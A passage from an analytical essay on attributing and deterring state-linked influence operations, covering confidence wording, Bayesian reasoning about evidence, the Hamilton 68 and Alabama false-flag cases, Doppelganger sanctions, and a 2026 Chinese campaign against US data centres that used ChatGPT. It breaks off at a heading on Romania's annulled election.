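Smith and Pamment were also on the team that tested the framework on Russian operations about Ukraine. The team concluded that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two types of evidence and a statement of the gaps. But evidence of two types is not necessarily independent. In the team's most detailed case, analysts started with more than 130,000 online messages from the second half of 2023 about corruption in Ukraine and narrowed them to 86 suspicious incidents. The team rated the behavioural and contextual evidence as high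 and the technical evidence as moderate to high.

The analysts had identified incidents as pro-Kremlin partly by their narratives and partly by the channels that spread them. Similarity to Russian state messaging then counted as contextual evidence and the presence of known Russian sources as technical evidence, although the selection method had already made both findings more likely. The coordinated posts and the instructions from a group called the Digital Army of Russia are better evidence, because the selection would not have produced them. Smith and colleagues' conclusion that the Russian state shaped or coordinated the operation may well be right, but it rests on fewer independent clues than the ratings suggest.

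In 2025 the EEAS introduced an "exposure matrix" that classifies channels by their connection to a state. Its latest report (March 2026) applies the matrix to the channels, about 3,000 in all, that appeared most often in the incidents it detected in 2025.

| Category | Connection to the state | Share of channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official | Openly part of the state | 2.5% |
| State-controlled | Outlets under state control | 7% |
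| State-linked | Covert, but attributed to a state | 4.5% |
| State-aligned | Covert and unattributed | 86% |

Elsewhere the same report gives the unattributed share as 91%. The difference between the two figures is close to the 4.5% of channels in the state-linked category, so the 91% probably includes those channels, about 150 in all, although the accompanying text says they belong with the attributed ones. With either figure, the great majority of channels are in the category with the weakest evidence. A line in the EEAS's network graph means that two channels appeared in the same incident, which could also happen if a genuine user repeated a false story.

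The EEAS also tracks "information manipulation sets", a term it shares with the French agency Viginum. A set is a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that analysts presume comes from one actor, even if they do not know which. This lets analysts study an operation for years without naming anyone. The EEAS classes CopyCop, the network of fake news websites, as aligned with Russia but not attributed, although the security firm Recorded Future calls it "Russia-linked".

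Microsoft based its method on Pamment and Smith's framework, which, according to Palmertz, was also one of the foundations of the EU matrix. So if Microsoft and the EEAS agree about an operation, they may share blind spots as well as evidence.

In an older scheme from research on hacking, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) distinguishes three levels of attribution. The tactical level concerns how an attack worked, the operational level what the attack was and what kind of attacker could have carried it out, and the strategic level who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree and argue that political judgement plays a larger part at the strategic level. For influence operations, the levels correspond roughly to the accounts, the operator and the sponsor. An investigator can be nearly certain at one level and guessing at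 the next, so a single confidence rating for the whole attribution would hide the difference.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which assigns probabilities to ordinary words:

| Wording | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
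| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the state is "very likely" the sponsor if the two clues about the reseller are independent, but there is only a "roughly even chance" that it is if they are not.

Microsoft adopted the usual American definitions of confidence levels, citing a 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the issue allows a solid judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious doubts about the sources.

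Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how strong the evidence for that judgement is. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might think that a state is probably the sponsor but have low confidence, because a single new document could overturn the judgement. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

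Specialists also confuse confidence with probability. Smith and colleagues compare several scales in a table that converts confidence into probability, giving "high confidence" in Microsoft's model as 60–79%, although Microsoft's paper gives no such numbers. In the table, 80% and above is "very high confidence", yet the same report describes a likelihood above 80% in the corruption case as "high". Readers cannot assume that "high confidence" means the same thing in two reports.

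*Case study: Attributing Endless Mayfly* recommends combining several indicators and stating a confidence level, because operators can plant false evidence and delete the real evidence. One way to test a confidence level is to check how often judgements at that level turn out to be right. In 2019, Citizen Lab had moderate confidence that Iran or an operator aligned with it ran Endless Mayfly. Six years later, Meta, which had much better data, attributed the operation to an Iranian organisation. A list of all such judgements and their outcomes would let us judge the confidence scale, but one success is not enough.

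### How companies phrase their doubts

Companies use a mixture of these terms, often without defining them.

| Wording | Subject | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: "likely run on behalf of a number of distinct clients" | The Mother-Child network | Who the clients were |
| OpenAI: "likely originated in China" | The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts | Which institution the users worked for |
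| Anthropic: "high confidence" | Links between the "Deadshot" persona and UAE officials | How much of the work reached them |
| Anthropic: "consistent with" public reporting | A group of Russian-speaking hackers | Whether other explanations fit equally well |
| EEAS: "Russia-aligned" | Operation Overload | Whether anyone in Russia ran or paid for it |

"Consistent with" is the weakest of these phrases. Anthropic wrote that its attribution of the hackers was consistent with public reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In Bayesian terms, the phrase means that the evidence is reasonably probable if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which the phrase doesn't cover. A wet pavement is consistent with rain, but also with a street-cleaning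 lorry. Anthropic did describe the group's targets and methods in detail, so readers can partly judge the second probability for themselves.

In its "Tech and Tariffs" report, OpenAI varied its wording with the evidence. It used "likely" both for the accounts' Chinese origin and for their connection to the X accounts that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data, and it had several clues for each judgement.

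The evidence for a link to an earlier operation was weaker. An X account that posted one of the ChatGPT-generated cartoons had also posted images attacking Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos. Accounts from "Nine-emdash Line", which OpenAI had exposed in October 2025, had shared the same images. OpenAI called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" but added that it reinforced the impression of a "nexus" of Chinese activity on X.

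The first half of that judgement is sound, because the images were public and anyone who wanted to attack Marcos could have copied them. The second half is riskier, because if a later investigator treats the "nexus" as established and starts from a higher probability, one shared set of images will have influenced two attributions.

OpenAI also cited motive as evidence. It noted that Spamouflage had attacked rare-earth companies after a Chinese five-year plan gave priority to their industry, and that the false claims about ChatGPT came soon after Beijing gave AI similar priority. This fits a Chinese sponsor, but Chinese plans name so many priority industries that a campaign against almost any large technology company would fit about as well.

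The other campaign in the same report blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and OpenAI could be more specific about who ran it. It judged that the users were likely on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, though it named neither the company nor the clients. One of the users' reports described how they set up accounts and tried to avoid detection.

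### When a company finds no evidence of government direction

Anthropic has repeatedly reported finding no evidence that a government directed an operation, and it reported something similar about the Awami League in the Bangladeshi case. Whether this means the operator was probably working alone depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to see evidence of outside direction if it existed.

Suppose there is an even chance that a party directed an operation. If it did, it probably gave the instructions by telephone or in a meeting, and perhaps only 20% of such operators would mention them to Claude. Finding no mention is then 80% likely if the party was involved and certain if it was not, so the chance of involvement falls only from 50% to 44%. If 90% of such operators would have mentioned the instructions, finding no mention would reduce the chance to 9%.

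The Bangladeshi operator mostly ran a script that requested headlines and stories in bulk, so the 20% figure is probably closer. The "Deadshot" case was different because the persona's master file described the campaign's purpose in detail. If that file had named no officials, the omission would have been stronger evidence.

Anthropic's wording is accurate and helps guard against overclaiming. It would be more informative if the company also described what it could see, such as whether the operator discussed clients at all. Without that, "no evidence" should leave readers about as uncertain as before, and it gives them no reason to suspect a hidden sponsor.

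### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the American think tank the German Marshall Fund, launched a website called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the project described as linked to Russian influence operations. The project kept the list of accounts secret, but many journalists reported the results as a record of what Russian bots were promoting.

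In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the site. Twitter's staff had reconstructed a list of 644 accounts and found that only 36 were registered in Russia, many of them linked to the state broadcaster RT. Yoel Roth, a senior member of Twitter's safety staff, had complained in 2017 that the list wrongly associated genuine right-leaning users with Russia. He wanted to challenge the site publicly, but Twitter did not.

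The Alliance replied that it had never claimed Russia controlled all the accounts. Its published description had included people who spread Russian themes by choice or without realising it. It blamed the press for the talk of bots and said it had tried to correct the mistake.

Going by the published description, the reply is fair. Being registered abroad does not clear the other 608 accounts either, because a Russian operator would usually want to look American. But "linked to" covered both a troll farm's account and that of a retired American who enjoyed RT's articles, and because the list was secret, nobody outside Twitter could check how many there were of each.

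Sharing Russian themes is also weak evidence that a particular account belongs to the operation because, as with detectors of AI text, the genuine users who match the criterion can far outnumber the operation's accounts. The EEAS's state-aligned category carries a similar risk, although the EEAS states that those channels are unattributed. A journalist who shortened "Russia-aligned" to "Russian" would wrongly imply that the channels had been attributed to Russia.

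### The false flag in Alabama

In October 2017 thousands of accounts with apparently Russian names began following Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Alabama. Newspapers reported it, and Moore's campaign blamed Democrats. In December 2018 the New York Times published details of an internal report on a secret $100,000 project by supporters of Moore's opponent, Doug Jones. The internal report described a "false flag" operation that had planted the idea that a Russian network of bots was supporting Moore.

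Jonathon Morgan, a researcher who took part in the project, had also helped develop Hamilton 68. He said the project was a small experiment to understand Russian methods and that he did not recall the bot scheme. Reid Hoffman, the billionaire whose money helped fund the project, apologised and said he had not known what it was doing. Jones won by about 22,000 votes, and there is no good evidence that a project of this size decided the result.

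Like other operators' reports, the internal report is good evidence of the project's aim, which was to make people blame Russia. It is weaker evidence that the project was responsible for every Russian-looking follower.

Bayes' rule shows how much a possible false flag should reduce confidence. If, for example, 5% of the campaigns that a state did not sponsor are deliberate imitations good enough to reproduce every clue that investigators use, then the clues are at most 20 times as likely if the state is the sponsor as if it is not. If the chance of state sponsorship was 10% before considering the clues, they can raise it to at most 69%. Ten Cyrillic names, or ten language slips of the kind that exposed the Burke Institute, cannot raise it further, because one imitator could produce them all.

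To go beyond that limit, investigators need evidence that an imitator could not easily fake, such as payment records from a bank or access to a device that the state's own staff use. In Alabama, the names and languages of the followers were public and easy to imitate. Twitter's records of who had created the accounts would have been much harder to fake, but the newspapers that reported the story did not have them.

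## Deterrence when the author is uncertain

A sponsor may decide against an influence operation because it expects to be identified and punished (deterrence by punishment) or because it expects the operation to achieve nothing (deterrence by denial). Only deterrence by punishment requires identifying the sponsor. When Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts in July 2018 without naming an operator, whoever ran them still lost their audience.

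### What it takes to deter a sponsor

Punishment deters a sponsor only if the chance of paying a penalty, times the cost of that penalty, exceeds the expected gain:

p × C > V − K

Here p is the chance that investigators identify the sponsor and somebody punishes it, C is the sponsor's loss from the punishment, V is the campaign's value to the sponsor, and K is the cost of running the campaign.

In the port-town example, suppose the sponsor is a rival port that would gain $500,000 from a delay to the container terminal. A campaign costs $200,000, so the port would net $300,000, but it would lose a $1 million contract if its role were exposed. The chance of exposure is 40% if its own staff run the accounts and 15% if it hires the marketing firm, because the phones, cards and servers then lead to the firm. Language models cut the cost of the campaign to $50,000.

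| Who does the work | Expected penalty | Expected gain | Does punishment deter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own staff | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Contractor | $150,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Own staff with language models | $400,000 | $450,000 | No |
| Contractor with language models | $150,000 | $450,000 | No |

To deter the port in the last row, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million. But using a model can also raise the chance of getting caught. If the port's staff describe their work to a hosted chatbot, as many operators have, the chance might rise from 40% to 50%. The expected penalty would then be $500,000, which would deter the port again. Staff who run an open-weight model on their own machines get the savings without this added risk.

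Similarly, if q is the chance that the campaign works, denial makes it not worth running unless q × V > K. Defenders would have to push q below 40% at the old cost of $200,000, and below 10% at $50,000. Cheaper labour therefore makes denial harder too, even though denial doesn't depend on knowing who is responsible.

### How one suspect hides behind another

The calculation above treats each sponsor separately. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that uncertainty about the culprit makes the decisions of all possible attackers depend on one another. In its model, developed with cyberattacks in mind, at most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for everything she knows about the attack's origin, such as the location of the servers.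 The signal may lead her to see an attack where there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one or suspect the wrong attacker. She uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each suspect is to be guilty and retaliates if the probability is high enough, because she gains from hitting the right target and loses from hitting the wrong one.

If retaliation costs an attacker 1, attacker i attacks when the gain is greater than

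Σ [π_i(s) − π_0(s)] × r_i(s)

The sum runs over all signals s, where π_i(s) is the chance of signal s if i attacks, π_0(s) is its chance if nobody attacks, and r_i(s) is the chance that the defender retaliates against i after signal s. The subtraction matters because only the *extra* risk of attacking deters an attacker. If a state expects foreign governments to blame it for genuine protest movements anyway, starting a fake one adds less risk.

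When a defender is unsure who ran a campaign, increased activity by one attacker can make another less suspect. Suppose a campaign's methods fit two states equally well, and one of them runs three campaigns for every one by the other. The chance that the less active state is responsible is then 25%. If the more active state doubles its activity, this falls to 14%, so the less active state faces less retaliation and has more reason to attack. The two states don't encourage each other to attack without limit, because suspicion depends on their relative activity. If both doubled their activity, each would be at least as suspect as before.

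In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate others. It prefers to imitate aggressive attackers whose work is easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe they are guilty. Russia fits that description, and the Alabama project set out to imitate it.

### When better information weakens deterrence

Some improvements in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence in the model, while others can backfire.

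| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens it |
| Detecting more attacks, and always identifying the new ones correctly | Strengthens it |
| Detecting more attacks, with identification as good as before | Strengthens it |
| Missing attacks that the defender would otherwise have pinned on the wrong suspect | Strengthens it |
| Detecting more attacks whose authors are especially hard to identify | Can weaken it |
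| Refining a signal that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation | Can weaken it |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the last row with a single possible attacker, which they compare to North Korea. The attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if an attack is at least as likely as a false alarm. At first the defender relies on a warning that appears after three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases where there was no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker takes a quarter of its opportunities and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of warnings.

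She then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. She always retaliates when she sees it. But a warning without the snippet is now weaker evidence of an attack, because some real attacks would have contained it and false alarms never do. She becomes less willing to retaliate after these warnings, so the attacker attacks more often, now a third of the time, even though she has strictly better information than before.

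Something similar could happen with influence operations. After several reports in which a model provider matched prompts to posts, a government might hesitate to blame anyone without such a match. Operators who use open-weight models would benefit.

In another of their examples, detection improves while identification gets worse. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure of the culprit. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi. Iran then starts to detect the attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi.

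An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some of those Saudi attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli from 76% to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and both Saudi Arabia and Israel attack whenever they can.

Investigators are in a similar position when they find more and more coordinated networks without learning who sponsors them. If the new networks look like the work of a familiar state but often aren't, they make it harder to hold that state responsible for the ones it did run.

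### Where models of cyberattacks fit badly

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, detecting an attack helps the defender only by letting her retaliate, so she is sometimes better off not noticing an attack she can't attribute. This doesn't apply to influence operations, because a platform can remove a network as soon as it finds it, whoever the author is.

The model also treats the attacker as one party, but an influence operation often has both an operator and a sponsor. Sanctions on a contractor may only make the client find another one. The harm is also less clear than in hacking, where the victim can usually count the stolen files or broken machines. Most of the posts in the operations above reached almost nobody. The defender in the model would always retaliate if she were sure of the culprit, but a real government might reasonably decide that punishing the sponsor of an unread campaign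 would draw more attention to it than its posts did.

A hacker may need only one successful intrusion, while an influence operation usually has to keep its accounts running for months. Defenders who miss the operation at first can still disrupt it later, which makes deterrence by denial more promising than it is against hacking.

### When it pays to blame someone publicly

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, studied the victim's decision to name a culprit. In their "blame game", the attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not, and the victim may not know which. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g. Blaming one that isn't vulnerable has a cost C, because the victim looks weak or invites reprisals. Staying silent has a cost n in public criticism. If the victim thinks there is a chance v that the attacker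 is vulnerable, blaming pays when

v × g − (1 − v) × C > −n

which is the same as v > (C − n) / (g + C). (The paper's conclusion misprints this formula.)

If g is 2, C is 4 and n is 1, the victim should blame the attacker when v is above 50%. If a public outcry raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 17%, although the evidence is the same. Governments under pressure may therefore name culprits on weaker grounds. Edwards and colleagues think that mounting pressure led the United States to blame Russia publicly in 2016, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would have much effect.

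As in the port-town example, a vulnerable attacker facing an unsure victim holds back if the chance that the victim knows enough to blame it, times the loss from blame, exceeds the gain from attacking. An attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's evidence. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely gains by improving its attribution and does better to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what it loses. They also cite a 2015 paper by Lindsay, who argued that deterrence works for high-value targets, while denial and defence are wiser for lower-value ones. Most influence operations probably involve lower-value targets.

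### Sanctions on Doppelganger's makers

Doppelganger is a useful test of punishment because uncertainty about the operator was not the main obstacle. Several independent sources identified the Social Design Agency (SDA), and governments have punished it by name. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023) sanctioned SDA, its partner company Structura and ANO Dialog. American sanctions followed eight months later, blocking any property that SDA and Structura had in the United States and generally barring Americans from dealing with them. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) describes the goal of sanctions as "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior", which gives a standard for judging the result.

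In September 2024 the United States seized 32 domains. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, using American domains for the benefit of people under sanctions was illegal, which made the payments for those domains money laundering. Imitating newspapers' names also broke trademark law. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on ANO Dialog the same day in *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response*. Britain also imposed sanctions, which the UK government describes in *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors*. Its *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* brings the British list up to May 2026.

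| Date | Who acted | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July 2023 | Council of the EU | Sanctions on SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog and SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze |
| 20 March 2024 | U.S. Department of the Treasury | Sanctions on SDA, Structura, Gambashidze and Structura's head, Nikolai Tupikin |
| 4 September 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice | Seizure of 32 domains |
| 4 September 2024 | U.S. Department of the Treasury | Sanctions on ANO Dialog, its subsidiary and its head, Vladimir Tabak |
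| 28 October 2024 | UK government | Sanctions on SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog and three senior figures |
| November 2025 | UK government | Sanctions on AEZA Group, which supplied hosting for SDA's campaigns |
| 11 May 2026 | UK government | Sanctions on 49 more SDA employees, a new SDA vehicle and two senior ANO Dialog employees |

The operation continued after each of these steps. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used leaked screenshots of SDA's advertising accounts and earlier findings to estimate that, after the EU's sanctions, SDA's adverts drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000 there. New sites connected to the seized American domains appeared within a month of the seizure. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* counted 959 Doppelganger posts on X between 3 November and 4 December 2024, just after the first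 British sanctions.

*Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (DomainTools, 2026) describes the infrastructure as operating continuously from 2022 to 2026. In late May 2026, a few weeks after Britain listed the 49 employees, Doppelganger resumed targeting France and Germany on Meta's platforms. The only long break Meta reported, in early 2026, did not closely follow any of the actions in the table.

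By the Treasury's standard, the sanctions have not worked so far. The chance of identification was close to 100%, so the deterrence condition suggests that the penalty was too small. SDA's staff live in Russia, and presumably few of them own property in London or New York. Their sponsor was already under heavy sanctions over a war that matters far more to it than a PR contract. In the terms of the blame game, neither was vulnerable, so better attribution would have changed little.

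This doesn't show that sanctions are useless. Nobody knows how much larger the campaign would have been without them, and they may have discouraged firms elsewhere from taking similar work. They also affect companies that, unlike SDA, have something to lose. A domain registrar, hosting company or advertising platform with Western customers may drop SDA to stay within the law, and the American sanctions helped provide the legal grounds for the seizures. In these ways, sanctions cut off SDA's supplies more than they punish it.

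Baliga and colleagues offer some support for that approach. They found that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should add pressure on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. They also found that adding a milder punishment can weaken deterrence, because the defender is tempted to use it when a harsher one would have worked better. A government that can always add more names to a list may have that problem.

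### Displacement after takedowns

Meta drew a similar conclusion in August 2026 from its work on influence operations, fraud, spyware and terrorism: "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Years of pressure had turned Doppelganger from one high-volume operation into several smaller campaigns. Spyware companies that had faced sanctions or lawsuits came back under new names. After Britain sanctioned the websites Euromore and Golos in December 2025, both stopped their regular activity. By May 2026, Britain was sanctioning Euroview and Govorit, which it described as their replacements.

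Meta argues that disruption still raises the cost of doing business, and that defenders should try to raise it "faster than adversaries can absorb it". Suppose each week of activity is worth $1,000 to an operator, and replacing its accounts after a takedown costs $4,000. Returning is profitable only if the new accounts survive for more than four weeks. If language models and ready-made accounts cut the replacement cost to $1,000, the platform has to find the new accounts within a week to make returning unprofitable, so a takedown that would once have ended a campaign may now only interrupt it.

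Some evidence suggests that pressure has made Doppelganger less effective. By late 2024 its adverts on Meta's platforms consisted of images with a little text and no links to its websites, and it wasn't building an audience. Its makers' newer campaigns were also small. About 1,300 accounts followed the Pages of the SDA network aimed at the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog's two networks had about 9,600 and 8,000 followers on Facebook.

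By contrast, about 184,200 accounts followed the Pages that freelancers in France and Spain ran, probably for Russian individuals. Follower counts are a poor measure of influence because operators can buy followers. But we would expect this gap if defences work best against operators that platforms already know, and if sponsors respond by hiring people the platforms don't know. In that case, counting only Doppelganger's losses would overstate how much the takedowns achieved.

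Disruption also burdens defenders. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a group that researches disinformation, judged that defenders had "managed to wound but not kill the operation" known as Doppelganger. Each exposure took limited staff time and money and could bring legal costs and safety risks for researchers, while Doppelganger's operators seemed well funded. Raising an operator's costs by $1,000 is a poor bargain if it costs a small research group $10,000, unless the work also protects an audience or helps with later cases.

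### Whether exposure deters

Some operators may benefit from exposure, although the deterrence condition assumes that it harms them. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia studied more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents. They concluded that countermeasures had not had their intended effects and that SDA had exploited them to strengthen its position. If a takedown helps a contractor renew its contract, C is negative for the contractor, and a higher chance of exposure makes the work more attractive.

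Like other operators' reports, the documents are better evidence of how SDA presented exposure than of what its client believed. But the client seems to have received favourable accounts. The Treasury says senior Russian officials met in autumn 2022, the year Meta exposed the campaign, to discuss Doppelganger's "presumed success" and give guidance on future projects. In 2026 Britain still described SDA as tasked and funded directly by the Russian state.

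Inflated reports also weaken deterrence by denial. If a campaign fails but the sponsor hears that it reached millions, the sponsor has no reason to stop paying, so the defenders have protected the audience without deterring anyone.

A sponsor may also benefit directly from a reputation for interference. A state that wants people abroad to distrust their own elections benefits if they believe it can swing those elections. How an exposure describes an operation's impact therefore matters. Pamment and Tsurtsumia found that some Western analyses had overestimated Doppelganger's impact, and a contractor can show such an analysis to its client. The British announcement of October 2024 would have been less useful to SDA, because it said that SDA's bots and fake sites got little interaction and that SDA had considered buying views. Publishing an operation's measured reach, as OpenAI does with the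 Breakout Scale, lets the sponsor check its contractor's claims.

Even operators who enjoy publicity don't want every reader to know who they are. The Treasury reported that an adviser to ANO Dialog bought the domain rrn.world for one of Doppelganger's news brands to avoid using the old one, rrussianews.com, whose name pointed to Russia. Exposure can still spoil a campaign if it reaches the intended audience, even if exposure in a specialist report pleases the campaign's operators.

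Other sponsors have more to lose from exposure. The operation that Anthropic linked to UAE officials depended on appearing independent, and Reid Hoffman apologised when the Alabama project became public. Companies, candidates and governments that care about their standing in the countries they target are vulnerable in the sense described by Edwards and colleagues, who suggest that Chinese economic espionage against American companies may have fallen because China was vulnerable in this way.

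Exposure probably deters some sponsors of this kind, but takedown reports can't show how many, because they only describe operations that went ahead.

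## Rules and institutions that work with uncertain attribution

Governments and platforms can act against an influence operation without knowing who ordered it, but some measures need far more evidence than others. Mistakes also do more harm when the measures are more severe.

| Measure | What someone has to establish | Who suffers from a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing fake accounts | The accounts mislead people about who runs them | A genuine user, who can appeal |
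| Making platforms reduce the risk of manipulation | The service is open to manipulation | The platform, and users whose posts it removes out of caution |
| Labelling AI-generated content | A machine produced it | An author who wrote without AI |
| Labelling state media | Which government controls the outlet | An independent newsroom |
| Sanctions | Which person or firm took part | That person or firm |
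| Prosecution | A named defendant's guilt | The defendant |
| Annulling an election | Breaches serious enough to distort the vote | Everyone who voted |

Labelling state media requires judging whether funding or ownership amounts to control, even though the owner is usually publicly known. In April 2023 Twitter gave the American broadcaster NPR the "state-affiliated" label that it used for Russian and Chinese outlets, although only about 1% of NPR's budget came directly from the federal government. Twitter soon changed the label, then dropped such labels.

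The EU's rules on political advertising put the burden of disclosure on the buyer. Since October 2025, every political advert has had to name its sponsor, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy any in the three months before a vote. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. A dishonest sponsor can still pay a local freelancer to place the advert, but a regulator who discovers that the money wasn't the freelancer's can act without finding out whose it was.

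### Data Center Bandwagon

In June 2026 OpenAI described a campaign against American data centres that it called "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans. They asked for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The strips drew on a regional newspaper's reporting and blamed data centres for rising household bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the strips beside links to genuine news stories.

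Data centres were only one of the users' subjects. They also wanted insults aimed at Chinese dissidents, and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Teacher Li. They posed as Chinese immigrants and tried to persuade a former Chinese police officer on YouTube to criticise the United States. This variety fits OpenAI's judgement that they probably worked for a private Chinese contractor with provincial government clients. But having those clients doesn't show that any of them ordered a particular campaign. A provincial office may have commissioned the comic strips, or the company may have picked a subject it expected its clients to like.

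OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" (Axios, *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, 2026).

In late August, X reported finding a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. The sample posts it released used the same illustrations that OpenAI had published in June, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. The two companies therefore seem to have found at least partly the same campaign, so X's finding adds less than a separate discovery would. Graphika linked 119 accounts on ten platforms to the Chinese operation Spamouflage, according to *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026), which would be a more specific attribution than OpenAI's.

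The claims grew as other people repeated them. In *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote of operators working "on behalf of Beijing" and called for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them. OpenAI had mentioned only provincial clients. Renée DiResta, who used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, complains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that politicians inflated X's 200 accounts to 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition.

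### Calls for an investigation

Several demands for an inquiry came before OpenAI's report. In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mostly lobbies for the cryptocurrency industry, alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together against data centres. On 4 June the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. The lawmakers cited funding ties, overlapping messages and ideological alignment, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*. The next day, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that industry groups blamed China for what they believed were automated messages, while critics accused them of using China as a bogeyman.

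On 10 June, the day OpenAI published its findings, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute, not OpenAI (Cotton, 2026). After X's announcement, two senior House Republicans urged the tax authorities to examine whether the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt organisations against data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, Fox News).

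These politicians combined a claim with good evidence, that a Chinese company ran fake accounts about data centres, with one that has much less, that China pays American activists to oppose data centres. The fake accounts barely strengthen the second claim, because a company that can pose as Americans online doesn't need to hire real activists.

Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a huge data centre in Utah, said his team had found two Chinese "cells", a consultancy and a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade (WNYC, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). Those documents predate the dispute, so they can't rule out a later payment, but nobody has produced evidence of one. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" for his statements, and he now faces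 a defamation suit (Richards 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

Clemson researcher Darren Linvill told NPR that his team hadn't found much sign of a Chinese campaign. He couldn't rule out quiet payments, but thought the people talking about data centres were "real people with real passions". DiResta reports that Linvill reconstructed some of the activity after X's announcement and found that it had essentially no audience.

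Polls on data centres vary with the question, but most find widespread opposition. A Harvard/MIT poll found 32% of Americans against data centres in their area and 40% in favour, while Gallup found 71% against. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which 61% were opposed, which would be roughly 160 million adults. Even if X had found a thousand times as many accounts posting about data centres, there would have been only about one account for every 800 real opponents.

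OpenAI has a commercial interest here because it needs data centres and argues that building them is a matter of competition with China. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) calls the timing convenient. This interest could easily have affected which cases OpenAI chose to publish and how it introduced them. OpenAI described the infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership", which is a policy argument, not a finding.

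But OpenAI stressed that the debate was legitimate and the campaign a failure, which a company that wanted to discredit opponents of data centres would not do. Linvill, who has no stake in the industry, also found that the activity had little reach. But the attribution to a contractor rests on logs that nobody outside OpenAI has examined. It may well be right, and it was enough to justify banning the accounts, but not enough to justify sanctions on a provincial government.

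### Romania's annulled election

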